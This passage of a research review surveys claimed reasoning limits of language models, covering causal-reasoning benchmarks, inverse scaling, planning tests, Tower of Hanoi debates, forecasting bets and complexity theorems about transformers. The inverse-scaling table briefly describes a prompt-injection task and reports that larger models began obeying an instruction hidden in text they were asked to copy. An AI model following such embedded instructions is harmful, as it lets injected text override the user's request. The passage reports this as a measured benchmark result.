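Dai and colleagues generated their questions from new random graphs of up to ten variables. In their first version, 58% of the questions about doing and imagining needed only a calculation from a lower level, such as the plain comparison of recovery rates. They reduced this share to 38% in the final version. GPT-5.4-mini answered 46% of the final questions correctly. Its average across the kinds of question at each level was 53% for seeing, 46% for doing and 39% for imagining.

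The decline is consistent with causal steps being hard, but the model also failed nearly half of the questions about seeing, which involve no causal step, so much of its trouble must come from handling probabilities and graphs. It scored 33% to 36% on some kinds of yes-or-no question, below the 50% expected from guessing. It seems to have misunderstood those questions, which makes the total hard to interpret.

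Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, WhatIfBench, is closer to how people ask about causes. Its 220 open-ended questions, many adapted from public forums, include what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored 65 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59, and the other four models scored between 52 and 56. Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent stories often hide weak causal reasoning, in which models skip steps and drift from the hypothetical back to the real world.

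These questions have no single right answer, so a score of 65 does not mean that 65% of the answers were right. Half of the score is the share of causal links that another model, GPT-5.4, found clearly stated in the text, whether or not they are true. The other half is GPT-5.4's rating of how well the answer covered a list of requirements. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked the six models in the same order, so the ranking is fairly reliable. But without scores for people, nobody can say whether 65 is poor, since a historian asked to write a short answer would leave out steps too.

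*CausalDS* (2026) tests agents on causal problems in data science, where they can normally write and run code. This changes the task again, because software does the calculations and the agent's main job is to choose the right analysis, which is arguably the more causal part of the work. GPT-6 had pass rates of 96% and 90% in the benchmark's two rankings, compared with 81% and 69% for GPT-5.5.

The most informative test for this dispute would use questions like the drug example, where the plain comparison and the causal calculation give opposite answers. If a model answered these correctly with new graphs and meaningless names, it would be hard to argue that it was only repeating causal claims from its training data. A model would have a problem specific to causal reasoning if it failed these questions but could do the same arithmetic when told which formula to use.

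### Verdicts

| Claim and date | Condition | Verdict | Months | Cause of the change, or reason for no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models are far from reliable on CLadder's questions, December 2023 | Written reasoning | Overcome with help | 34 at most | Written-out reasoning, perhaps with some learned patterns |
| The same claim | Immediate answer | Persisting | 34 at the latest test | |
| Models do little better than chance on Corr2Cause, June 2023 | Written reasoning | No verdict | | Much better, but not yet reliable in 2025 |
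| Fine-tuned models fail when Corr2Cause's variables are renamed, June 2023 | Immediate answer | No verdict | | No comparable retest |
| Models only repeat causal statements, August 2023 | Familiar pairs | No verdict | | Knowledge of the names is enough |
| Most models are at chance on CounterBench, February 2025 | Any | No verdict | | Contradictory retests |
| Models fail many new questions at all three levels, May 2026 | Any | No verdict | | No leading model tested |
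| Models give weak answers to open what-if questions, August 2026 | Written answer | No verdict | | No human scores for comparison |

The CLadder verdict applies to CLadder's kind of question and shouldn't be read as a verdict on causal reasoning in general.

On Corr2Cause, o3-mini's best result missed 22% of the valid relations. That is too many to classify the limit as "overcome with help", but classifying it as "persisting" would require a failure by a leading 2026 model.

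## Task sets, markets and bets fixed in advance

Picking examples after seeing a model's answers can make the model look better or worse than it is. Alexander retested only prompts that an older model had failed, and Wu and colleagues kept only requests that a strong model had failed. One remedy is to fix the questions, the pass mark and the deadline before the models to be tested exist. Researchers have done this with task sets, and a few people have done so with bets and prediction markets.

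Fixing the terms in advance still leaves some problems. Questions that stay public for years can end up in the training text, and nobody can correct a badly worded question partway through. People who write a task set have also usually seen older models fail it, so a fair test starts with models released after the set was written.

### Tasks that larger models do worse

By 2022 researchers expected larger models to do better at almost everything. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered up to $250,000 in prizes for exceptions. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 entries, 11 of which won prizes.

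Each entrant supplied at least 300 questions of one kind, with evidence that GPT-3 models did worse on them as the models grew. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so nobody could win with questions that caused problems only for GPT-3. Paid workers answered a sample from each winning task and agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. All eleven winners got the lowest prize, $5,000. The organisers awarded no larger prizes, mainly because no entrant had shown convincingly that the failure would matter in practice.

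Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (November 2022). The largest model had 540 billion parameters and used almost five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. McKenzie and colleagues later added results for GPT-4 on some of the tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM, as size increases | GPT-4 |
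|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after many examples with the same answer | Rises | Nearly perfect |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not by how it turned out | Falls, then rises | 100% |
| Modus Tollens | Accept "no dog, so no pet" if every pet is a dog | Falls, then rises | Nearly perfect |
| Negated questions | Notice the word "not" | Falls, then rises | |
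| Significant figures | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Falls, then rises | |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its typo | Falls, then rises | |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Falls, then rises | Below chance |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Falls | Good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Falls | Mixed |
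| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Falls | |
| Prompt Injection | Ignore an instruction inside the text to be copied | Falls | |

As the PaLM models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. The models differ mainly in scale, so this is one of the cleaner tests of what scale alone can do.

Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier task that a model can do instead of the real one. Take the question "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". A small model answers at random and is right about half the time. A medium-sized model has learned that beagles are dogs but doesn't account for the "not", so it picks "dog" and scores below chance. A large enough model accounts for the "not" and picks "pigeon". Anyone who tested only the small and medium-sized models would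 conclude that larger models do worse.

This explanation fits the curves, but Wei and colleagues did not test it. Scores can also remain poor after a curve turns upwards. Even the best model was near chance on the negated questions, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the smallest on Resisting Correction and Memo Trap.

Results also depended heavily on the prompt. With a single worked example, performance no longer fell as models grew on any of the four remaining tasks. Adding written steps helped further, and brought PaLM models of every size close to 100% on Modus Tollens. That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the right answer to every question in the task is "yes". The small models that scored near 100% without any steps may just have tended to give that answer.

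GPT-4's worst result was on Memo Trap, where it scored below every GPT-3 model. The task might, for example, ask for a quotation that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", so the model has to avoid writing "fonder". That is harder for a model that has memorized the quotation better, so this failure could plausibly grow with model size. Results on Prompt Injection got worse for a similar reason. Larger models got better at copying the text up to a certain size, but beyond it they began to follow the instruction hidden in the text.

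More recently, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning models, with tasks designed so that accuracy falls as the model reasons for longer, rather than as its parameter count grows.

### BIG-Bench Hard and its successor

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing language models. In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of them to form BIG-Bench Hard, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their criteria. They first excluded tasks with more than three parts, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores or no simple way of marking, and then any task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater. Selecting by rule prevented anyone from hand-picking tasks, but the last step guaranteed that the models of the day would compare poorly with people.

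Those models had answered without writing out any steps. When Suzgun and colleagues asked for written steps in the same paper that reported the limit, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks and PaLM on 10.

By February 2025, 28 months later, leading models scored above 90% and developers had stopped reporting their scores on the test, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes features that make the test easier. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and five more have at most five. Some tasks also have shortcuts. In one, the model has to name a shape from drawing commands, and the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three line commands.

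Kazemi and colleagues replaced each task with a harder one that needs similar skills. They kept raising the difficulty until two Google models, one with reasoning and one without, both scored below 70% on each task. For a task about true-or-false expressions, they first tried making the expressions longer, but the model treated each one as a line of Python code and still got it right.

The best model without special training in reasoning scored 9.8% on the new set, and the best reasoning model scored 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which give the weakest tasks much more influence than an ordinary average does. For two tasks with scores of 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, but the harmonic mean is

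2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 18%

Measured by plain accuracy, the best scores were 23.9% and 54.2%. These results all date from early 2025, so they don't show where the leading models of late 2026 stand.

### Stacking blocks

PlanBench, which Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues released in June 2022, has been the main test of their claim that language models "still can't plan". In its best-known task, the model gets an arrangement of stacked blocks and has to list the moves that turn it into another. Only the top block of a stack can move. If A sits on B and the goal is B on A, the shortest plan has four steps: unstack A, put it down, pick up B, and stack it on A.

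Mystery Blocksworld is a disguised version of Blocksworld that keeps the rules but renames the moves and facts. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the moves are called "attack", "feast", "succumb" and "overcome", and "attack" is possible only when facts called "province", "planet" and "harmony" hold. The new names make no difference to an ordinary planning program, but a language model can no longer draw on what people have written about stacking blocks.

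*PlanBench* (2022) calls GPT-4 and an instruction-trained GPT-3 "pretty ineffective" at reasoning about actions and change. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives scores for later models on the same 600 problems, which have three to five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The last two rows come from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which ran 50 of the disguised problems three times. The prompts in the first six rows included no worked examples.

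| Model | Ordinary blocks | Disguised blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 57% | 19% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | | 97% |

Before o1, the gap between the columns supported the critics. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate them back into blocks. Then o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved nearly all of the ordinary problems and about half of the disguised ones. To check whether it had seen the disguise in training, Valmeekam and colleagues made a new one out of random strings. o1-preview still solved 37% of the problems, so exposure to the old disguise can't explain most of its success.

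o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this in 27% of cases and usually wrote out a plan instead. A hundred problems cost about $42 with o1-preview and 65 cents with GPT-4o, while a free planning program solved every problem in about a quarter of a second.

GPT-5.4's 33% looks odd beside these results. It averaged 28% over the four PlanBench tasks that La Malfa and colleagues used, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. Such a large reversal suggests a difference in settings, perhaps in how much the model reasoned, rather than in ability. The marking is also a weakness, because GPT-5-mini marked each plan by comparing it with a reference answer. When it marked GPT-5.4's disguised plans three times, the scores differed by six percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap between 33%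 and 97%.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp avoided both problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including block-stacking with up to 477 blocks, and used a program to check every plan. The models could not use tools. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names.

| Solver | Ordinary names, solved of 360 | Random names, solved of 360 |
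|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly outperformed it on the ordinary tasks and nearly matched it on the disguised ones, but used far more computing power.

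Gemini's written reasoning shows that, despite the random names, it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task from their structure, including block-stacking. It never recognised the other four, yet the random names only reduced the number of those tasks it solved from 141 to 134. Remembering familiar puzzles therefore can't account for much of its success.

Kambhampati's strong claim from 2024, that language models can't plan by themselves, is harder to score because it depends on what counts as a language model. Valmeekam and colleagues treat o1 as a fundamentally different kind of system. If reasoning models count as language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro's results refute the claim. Otherwise, GPT-4.1 solving 20 of 360 tasks is only weak evidence against it.

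Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding any plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested this with block problems whose shortest solution they could calculate. Each goal was a single tower made of blocks from different stacks, with its bottom block already on the table. Every block on top of a needed one takes two steps to clear away, and every needed block except the bottom one takes two steps to place:

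shortest plan = 2 × (blocks to clear) + 2 × (needed blocks − 1)

If three needed blocks have three, one and no blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 2 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 12 steps. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 needed blocks. In the series that increased the number of needed blocks, it solved about 58% of the problems and found the shortest plan for only 21%, although Bohnet and colleagues write of "near-perfect precision". When each stack contained two needed blocks, so that the model could no longer clear the stacks independently, it found the shortest plan for 10%.

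### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the best-known argument that reasoning models reach a hard limit. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge one step at a time: the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, a river crossing and block-stacking.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player first has to move all the others out of the way, and afterwards has to move them back on top. So if M(n) is the number of moves for n disks,

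M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and began to fail at around eight, which take 255. Every reasoning model tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell to about zero accuracy on every puzzle once it was hard enough. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

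The main reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. It was written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus and makes three objections.

The strongest objection concerns the river crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked every answer to these cases wrong. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that these cases are impossible. It gives a general condition that a boat with k places, where k is less than four, can carry at most 2k − 1 pairs across, so a boat for three can carry at most five. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which is solvable in 11 moves, so the impossible puzzles don't explain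 that failure.

Lawsen's second objection is that long answers run into output limits. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. Its last column shows the chance of an error-free list if a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
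| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost none |

The models had up to 64,000 tokens, enough for 12 disks, so the token limit can't explain failures at eight or nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. Lawsen argues that the models stopped before reaching it, and cites one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some of the failures, but not the wrong moves. With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50, although it got past move 100 with ten disks. Small errors that add up are a better explanation for much of the decline, as they were in long multiplication.

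Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports "very high accuracy" in a small number of trials. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, and writing one shows that a model knows the method, not that it can carry it out. When Shojaee and colleagues gave models the solution method, the models still failed to execute it, which suggests the same division. A person who had to write down 1,023 moves without a mistake might well fail too, but neither side tested people.

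Later models can solve longer problems. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size without help. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps, longer than the list of moves for ten disks. Length still causes failures, though. In versions of the box-pushing game Sokoban with corridors of 90 to 100 squares, La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 succeeded 34% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 76%.

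### Two questions about Euler

In January 2023 Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. He also opened two questions on the prediction site Manifold about what models would be able to do by 2026.

- Add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. (92 + 76 = 168.)
- Name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead.)

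The researcher who tested chains of facts around the start of 2026 also tried these questions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the first correctly in all 128 attempts. On the second, Gemini 3 Pro was right about 80% of the time when a list of irrelevant numbers followed the question, and 20% of the time without the list. Opus 4.5 never got it right in 128 attempts.

The second question looks only slightly harder, but the network can't look up the element until it has the sum.

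Gao fixed the wording three years ahead, so nobody could pick an easy question afterwards. But each market had only one question, which a model could pass if it had already seen the answer, so the researcher wrote new questions of both kinds.

| Kind of question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 86% | 89% |
| Element whose number is the sum of two facts | 7% | 36% |

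The results on new sums show that the first success was mostly genuine. Gemini's 80% on the cube question overstates its ability, perhaps because the number of faces on a cube is easy to recall. The researcher thought both markets should resolve to "yes", but conceded that the original terms probably didn't allow the worked examples in Gemini's prompt. For the cube question, starting the model's reply differently made those examples unnecessary.

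### The image bet

Scott Alexander's bet of June 2022 is about image generators, so it is only indirect evidence about language models, but it concerns the same ability to combine known parts. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to go away within months. A reader, Vitor, replied that the problems arose because the system had no internal model of the world, and that solving them "seems AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence.

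*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator would get five prompts, such as a stained-glass image of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's beak, and make ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. The blogger Gwern would settle any disagreement.

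Best-of-ten is a generous standard. If each image has a chance q of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

With q at only 10%, this is already 65%. A generator could therefore win while getting most of its images wrong.

| Date | Generator | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
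| September 2022 | The same images | 1 of 5 | Staff of the data-labelling company Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Edwin Chen of Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won the three-year bet in three months. Readers protested that the details were wrong, and Marcus argued that a handful of pictures could not show that the problem was solved. Surge's staff sided with the critics because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim. He had stood to gain and scored the images at three, while people with nothing to gain scored them at one, so a bet needs an independent judge as well as a pass mark.

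In the final test, ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right on its first try, which was much better than the terms required. The prompts had been public for three years, so a developer could have trained on them, but Alexander doesn't report any sign of this. He also tried a new, harder prompt, with a fox in lipstick holding a basketball and reading a newspaper while a raven with a key sat on its shoulder, and the generator still got details wrong. Vitor was wrong about the five prompts, but it remained unclear how many details a generator can combine.

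### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024 Marcus made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. It lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

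The bet has about a year left. A proof checker can verify success on the last of those tasks, but others require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize or discoveries worthy of a Nobel. The two sides could easily disagree about whether a book or discovery qualifies, as Alexander and his readers disagreed about the llama.

### Verdicts

| Claim and date | Condition | Verdict | Months | Cause of the change, or reason for no verdict |
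|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models do worse on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, 2022 to 2023 | Immediate answer | Overcome | Under 12 | Scale, plus something unknown in GPT-4 |
| Larger models do worse on the other nine winning tasks, 2022 to 2023 | Immediate answer | No verdict | | Mixed results up to GPT-4 |
| Models fall short of the average rater on BIG-Bench Hard, October 2022 | Written reasoning | Overcome with help, provisionally | 28 | Written-out reasoning and better models |
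| Models do poorly on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, February 2025 | Written reasoning | No verdict | | Scores only from early 2025 |
| Models can't plan with ordinary blocks, June 2022 | Written reasoning | Overcome with help | 27 | Training to reason in writing |
| Models can't plan with disguised blocks, June 2022 | Written reasoning | Overcome with help, provisionally | At least 42 | Training to reason in writing |
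| Models rarely recognise impossible planning problems, September 2024 | Written reasoning | No verdict | | No comparable retest |
| Reasoning models collapse on longer puzzles, June 2025 | Full list of moves | No verdict | | Later models last longer, but the tests differ |
| The same claim, for the Tower of Hanoi | Answer as a program | Overcome with help, provisionally | 0 | Code |
| Models can't add two recalled facts, January 2023 | Immediate answer | Overcome, provisionally | About 35 | Unknown |
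| Models can't name the element for such a sum, January 2023 | Immediate answer | No verdict | | 36% on new questions, with no test of newer models |
| Image generators can't combine details correctly, June 2022 | Five fixed prompts | Overcome, provisionally | 36 | Better image generators |
| AI won't do eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, December 2024 | Any | Open until the end of 2027 | | |

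The verdict on BIG-Bench Hard is provisional because the scores above 90% come from published questions, some of which have shortcuts. The same concern applies to o1-preview's 98% on ordinary block-stacking problems, but results on Corrêa and colleagues' new and much larger problems support the block-stacking verdict. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of their 45 block-stacking tasks, six more than Scorpion Maidu.

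The verdict on disguised blocks problems depends on results from Google's models. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the small problems. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of the 45 large problems from Corrêa and colleagues, while GPT-5 solved only 12.

The 35 months for adding two facts end with a test in which the best model still missed about one new sum in ten.

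## Mathematical proofs of what a transformer cannot compute

Since 2019, computer scientists have proved theorems about what transformers cannot compute. Researchers have used them to explain why language models fail at logic, long multiplication and combining facts.

### What the theorems assume

A typical limit theorem has the form "for every transformer of a certain kind, there is some input that it answers wrongly". It usually holds under four conditions.

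- The number of layers stays the same, however long the input is.
- The numbers inside the network have limited precision. In many of the theorems, doubling the input length allows only a small, constant number of extra bits.
- The network answers immediately.
- Inputs can have any length.

Because of the last condition, a network counts as unable to do a task even if its first mistake comes on an input of a billion tokens. A larger network might get that input right and first fail at two billion. The theorems rule out a single network that works at every length. They don't imply that no model will ever pass a particular test, since every test has a longest question and a large enough network could in principle store all the answers.

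### Threshold circuits and parity

Computer scientists often state these limits in terms of circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which takes some bits (ones and zeros) and outputs one bit. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) explains that depth corresponds to running time on an ideal computer that can do any number of things in parallel.

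A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of its input bits are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. A transformer is similar in that it has a fixed number of layers, each layer handles all the tokens at once, and attention adds up information from many of them.

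Parity is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The string 10110101 has five, so its parity is odd. A threshold circuit can compute this in two layers. The first has eight gates, which check whether the string contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on.

| At least this many 1s? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate's output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

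The second layer is a single gate. It counts the odd-numbered gates that output "yes" (here 1, 3 and 5) and the even-numbered gates that output "no" (here 6 and 8), for a total of five. For any eight-bit string, this count is five if the number of 1s is odd and four if it is even, so the gate only has to check whether the count is at least five. Longer strings need more gates but no more layers, so parity is in TC0.

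A model that can write out steps can use a simpler method, reading one bit at a time and writing down whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word written | Odd | Odd | Even | Odd | Odd | Even | Even | Odd |

Each step needs only the last word written and the next bit. If the bit is 1, the network writes a different word, and otherwise it repeats the last one. The written words store the state of the calculation, so the network does only one small step at a time, even for a string of a million bits.

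For some problems, nobody knows a shallow method. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a long list describes how someone rearranges the cups. Following the ball step by step is easy. Parity is the same game with two cups, where each 1 swaps them, so counting the swaps is enough. With five cups, counting no longer works because the order of the rearrangements matters. Most computer scientists believe that no TC0 circuits can solve the five-cup game at every length. This would follow from the unproven conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1, where NC1 is a class of circuits whose depth grows slowly with the length of the input.

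### Brackets and negations

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity or check whether brackets match. In hard attention, each attention head takes information only from the position with the highest score.

1. Fix a small share of the input symbols at values that attract the attention of the first layer's heads.
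2. Each position in the first layer now depends on only a few of the remaining symbols.
3. Do the same for every later layer.
4. The final answer now depends on a limited number of symbols, and this number does not grow with the input.
5. In a long enough string, flip a bit that the network ignores. The correct parity changes, but the network's answer does not.

Hahn connected parity to stacked negations, as in "it is not true that it is not true that…", and brackets to clauses nested inside other clauses. The theorem thus seemed to support the claim that transformers cannot handle the logic and grammar of language. But because transformers worked so well in practice, Hahn suggested that models too weak for the formal languages of linguistic theory might still approximate natural language well.

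That conclusion has held up better. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers can check whether brackets nested up to D deep are correctly matched. People seldom nest clauses more than a few levels deep, so a few layers are enough to handle the nesting in ordinary sentences.

Real transformers also use "soft" attention, which can count because it mixes information from all positions. Hahn's result for soft attention is weaker and needs extra assumptions. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou write in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that Hahn's limits seem to apply only to unrealistically long inputs. They add that other researchers have found transformers that compute both functions reliably for all practical purposes.

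### Transformers as shallow circuits

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit for more realistic transformers. If the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a TC0 circuit can compute everything the network computes when it answers immediately. With so few bits, the network cannot store a long text in one value, so it has to spread the work over many positions in parallel.

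They suggest that this limit comes from the parallel design that makes transformers fast to train, and that any equally parallel design would have similar limits. They call this a potential weakness of scaling, which lends support to the common claim that making models larger will not by itself enable them to reason. They also list planning among the problems that such transformers cannot solve perfectly if conjectures like the one above hold.

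The planning result isn't very informative about transformers in particular, because no known fast program solves every planning problem either. The results for two other problems on the list, solving systems of linear equations and reasoning with simple if-then rules, are more informative because ordinary programs do both quickly.

The conjectures themselves look very hard to prove. In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow treats TC0 as a rough model of neural networks. Fortnow points out that if each input length can have its own circuit, nobody can rule out that TC0 contains NEXP, an enormous class that includes problems known to take exponential time. Fortnow would find that incredibly surprising, but also thinks AI has shown such circuits to be far more powerful than anyone expected. When a reader asked why the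 model assumes constant depth even though each new generation of networks has more layers, the reply conceded that such theory is hard to match with real systems.

Belief among experts is also weaker evidence than it used to be. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture from 1999 about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The transformer theorems don't depend on it, but the case for it also rested partly on many people having failed to find a fast method. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains that a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture of this kind, would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of a neural network's weights fails.

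### Combining facts in a single layer

Peng and colleagues tried to find an impossible task closer to what people ask of chatbots. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of every person in a town and then the profession of every mother, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. They proved that a single transformer layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

n × log₂ n > H × (d + 1) × p

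where n is the number of people, H is the number of attention heads, d is the size of each head's output and p is the precision in bits.

The proof models the layer as communication between three people. Grace knows who everybody's mother is, Faye knows everybody's profession, and Xavier has to name the profession of a particular person's mother. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Faye doesn't know which mother matters, so she has to send the whole list of professions, which takes about n × log₂ n bits. But the layer can pass on at most H × (d + 1) × p bits from Faye's part of the prompt, so some of the list is lost if it is longer than that.

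For a hypothetical layer with 100 heads, outputs of size 100 and 16-bit precision, the right-hand side is 161,600 bits. The theorem then applies to towns of more than about 12,000 people. With 24,000 people and random professions, the layer must get at least 18% of questions wrong on average. This lower bound never rises above a third, however large the town.

Peng and colleagues present this as a root cause of hallucination, in which a model's answer contradicts its prompt or training text. In one of their examples, a model could not give the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, even though the prompt stated who the father was and when he was born. They also say the proof shows that composition is "an inherent weakness of the Transformer architecture". This goes further than the theorem, which covers transformers with one layer and prompts about thousands of people. GPT-3 has 96 layers,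 and the Chopin question needs only two facts. They acknowledge both limits and say only that they suspect deeper models have the same weakness.

A later theorem does cover several layers and needs no unproved conjecture. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Lijie Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer with L layers cannot follow a chain of L functions if

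H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. For two layers the exponent is 1/256. With the same invented numbers, the prompt would need at least 160,000²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with more than 1,300 digits, before the theorem applied. It is an important result in theory, but it can't explain any failure that anyone has seen.

Peng and colleagues also have a result for transformers with many layers, which depends on a conjecture about memory. A transformer's immediate answer takes very little working memory to compute, because a program can recalculate intermediate values instead of storing them. If the conjecture is true, some problems need more memory than that, including evaluating a circuit of any given design. Peng and colleagues say this result goes a long way towards explaining the failures at multiplication and logic puzzles in *Faith and Fate*, since long multiplication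 is also a circuit.

The argument fails for multiplication because a shallow circuit can multiply, even if evaluating arbitrary circuits is hard. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) cites work on constant-depth threshold circuits for division and for multiplying many numbers. Threshold gates can count, so they can add many partial products in parallel instead of carrying from column to column.

### What written steps add

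These theorems do not apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps, as Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022. Such a model takes its own output as input, so its number of layers no longer limits the length of a calculation.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) credits Pérez, Marinković and Barceló with proving in 2019 that a transformer with unlimited written steps can compute anything a Turing machine can, and therefore anything any computer can. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains how such proofs usually work. The written tokens record the machine's current state and memory contents, and the network carries out the machine's steps one by one, much as with the words "odd" and "even" above.

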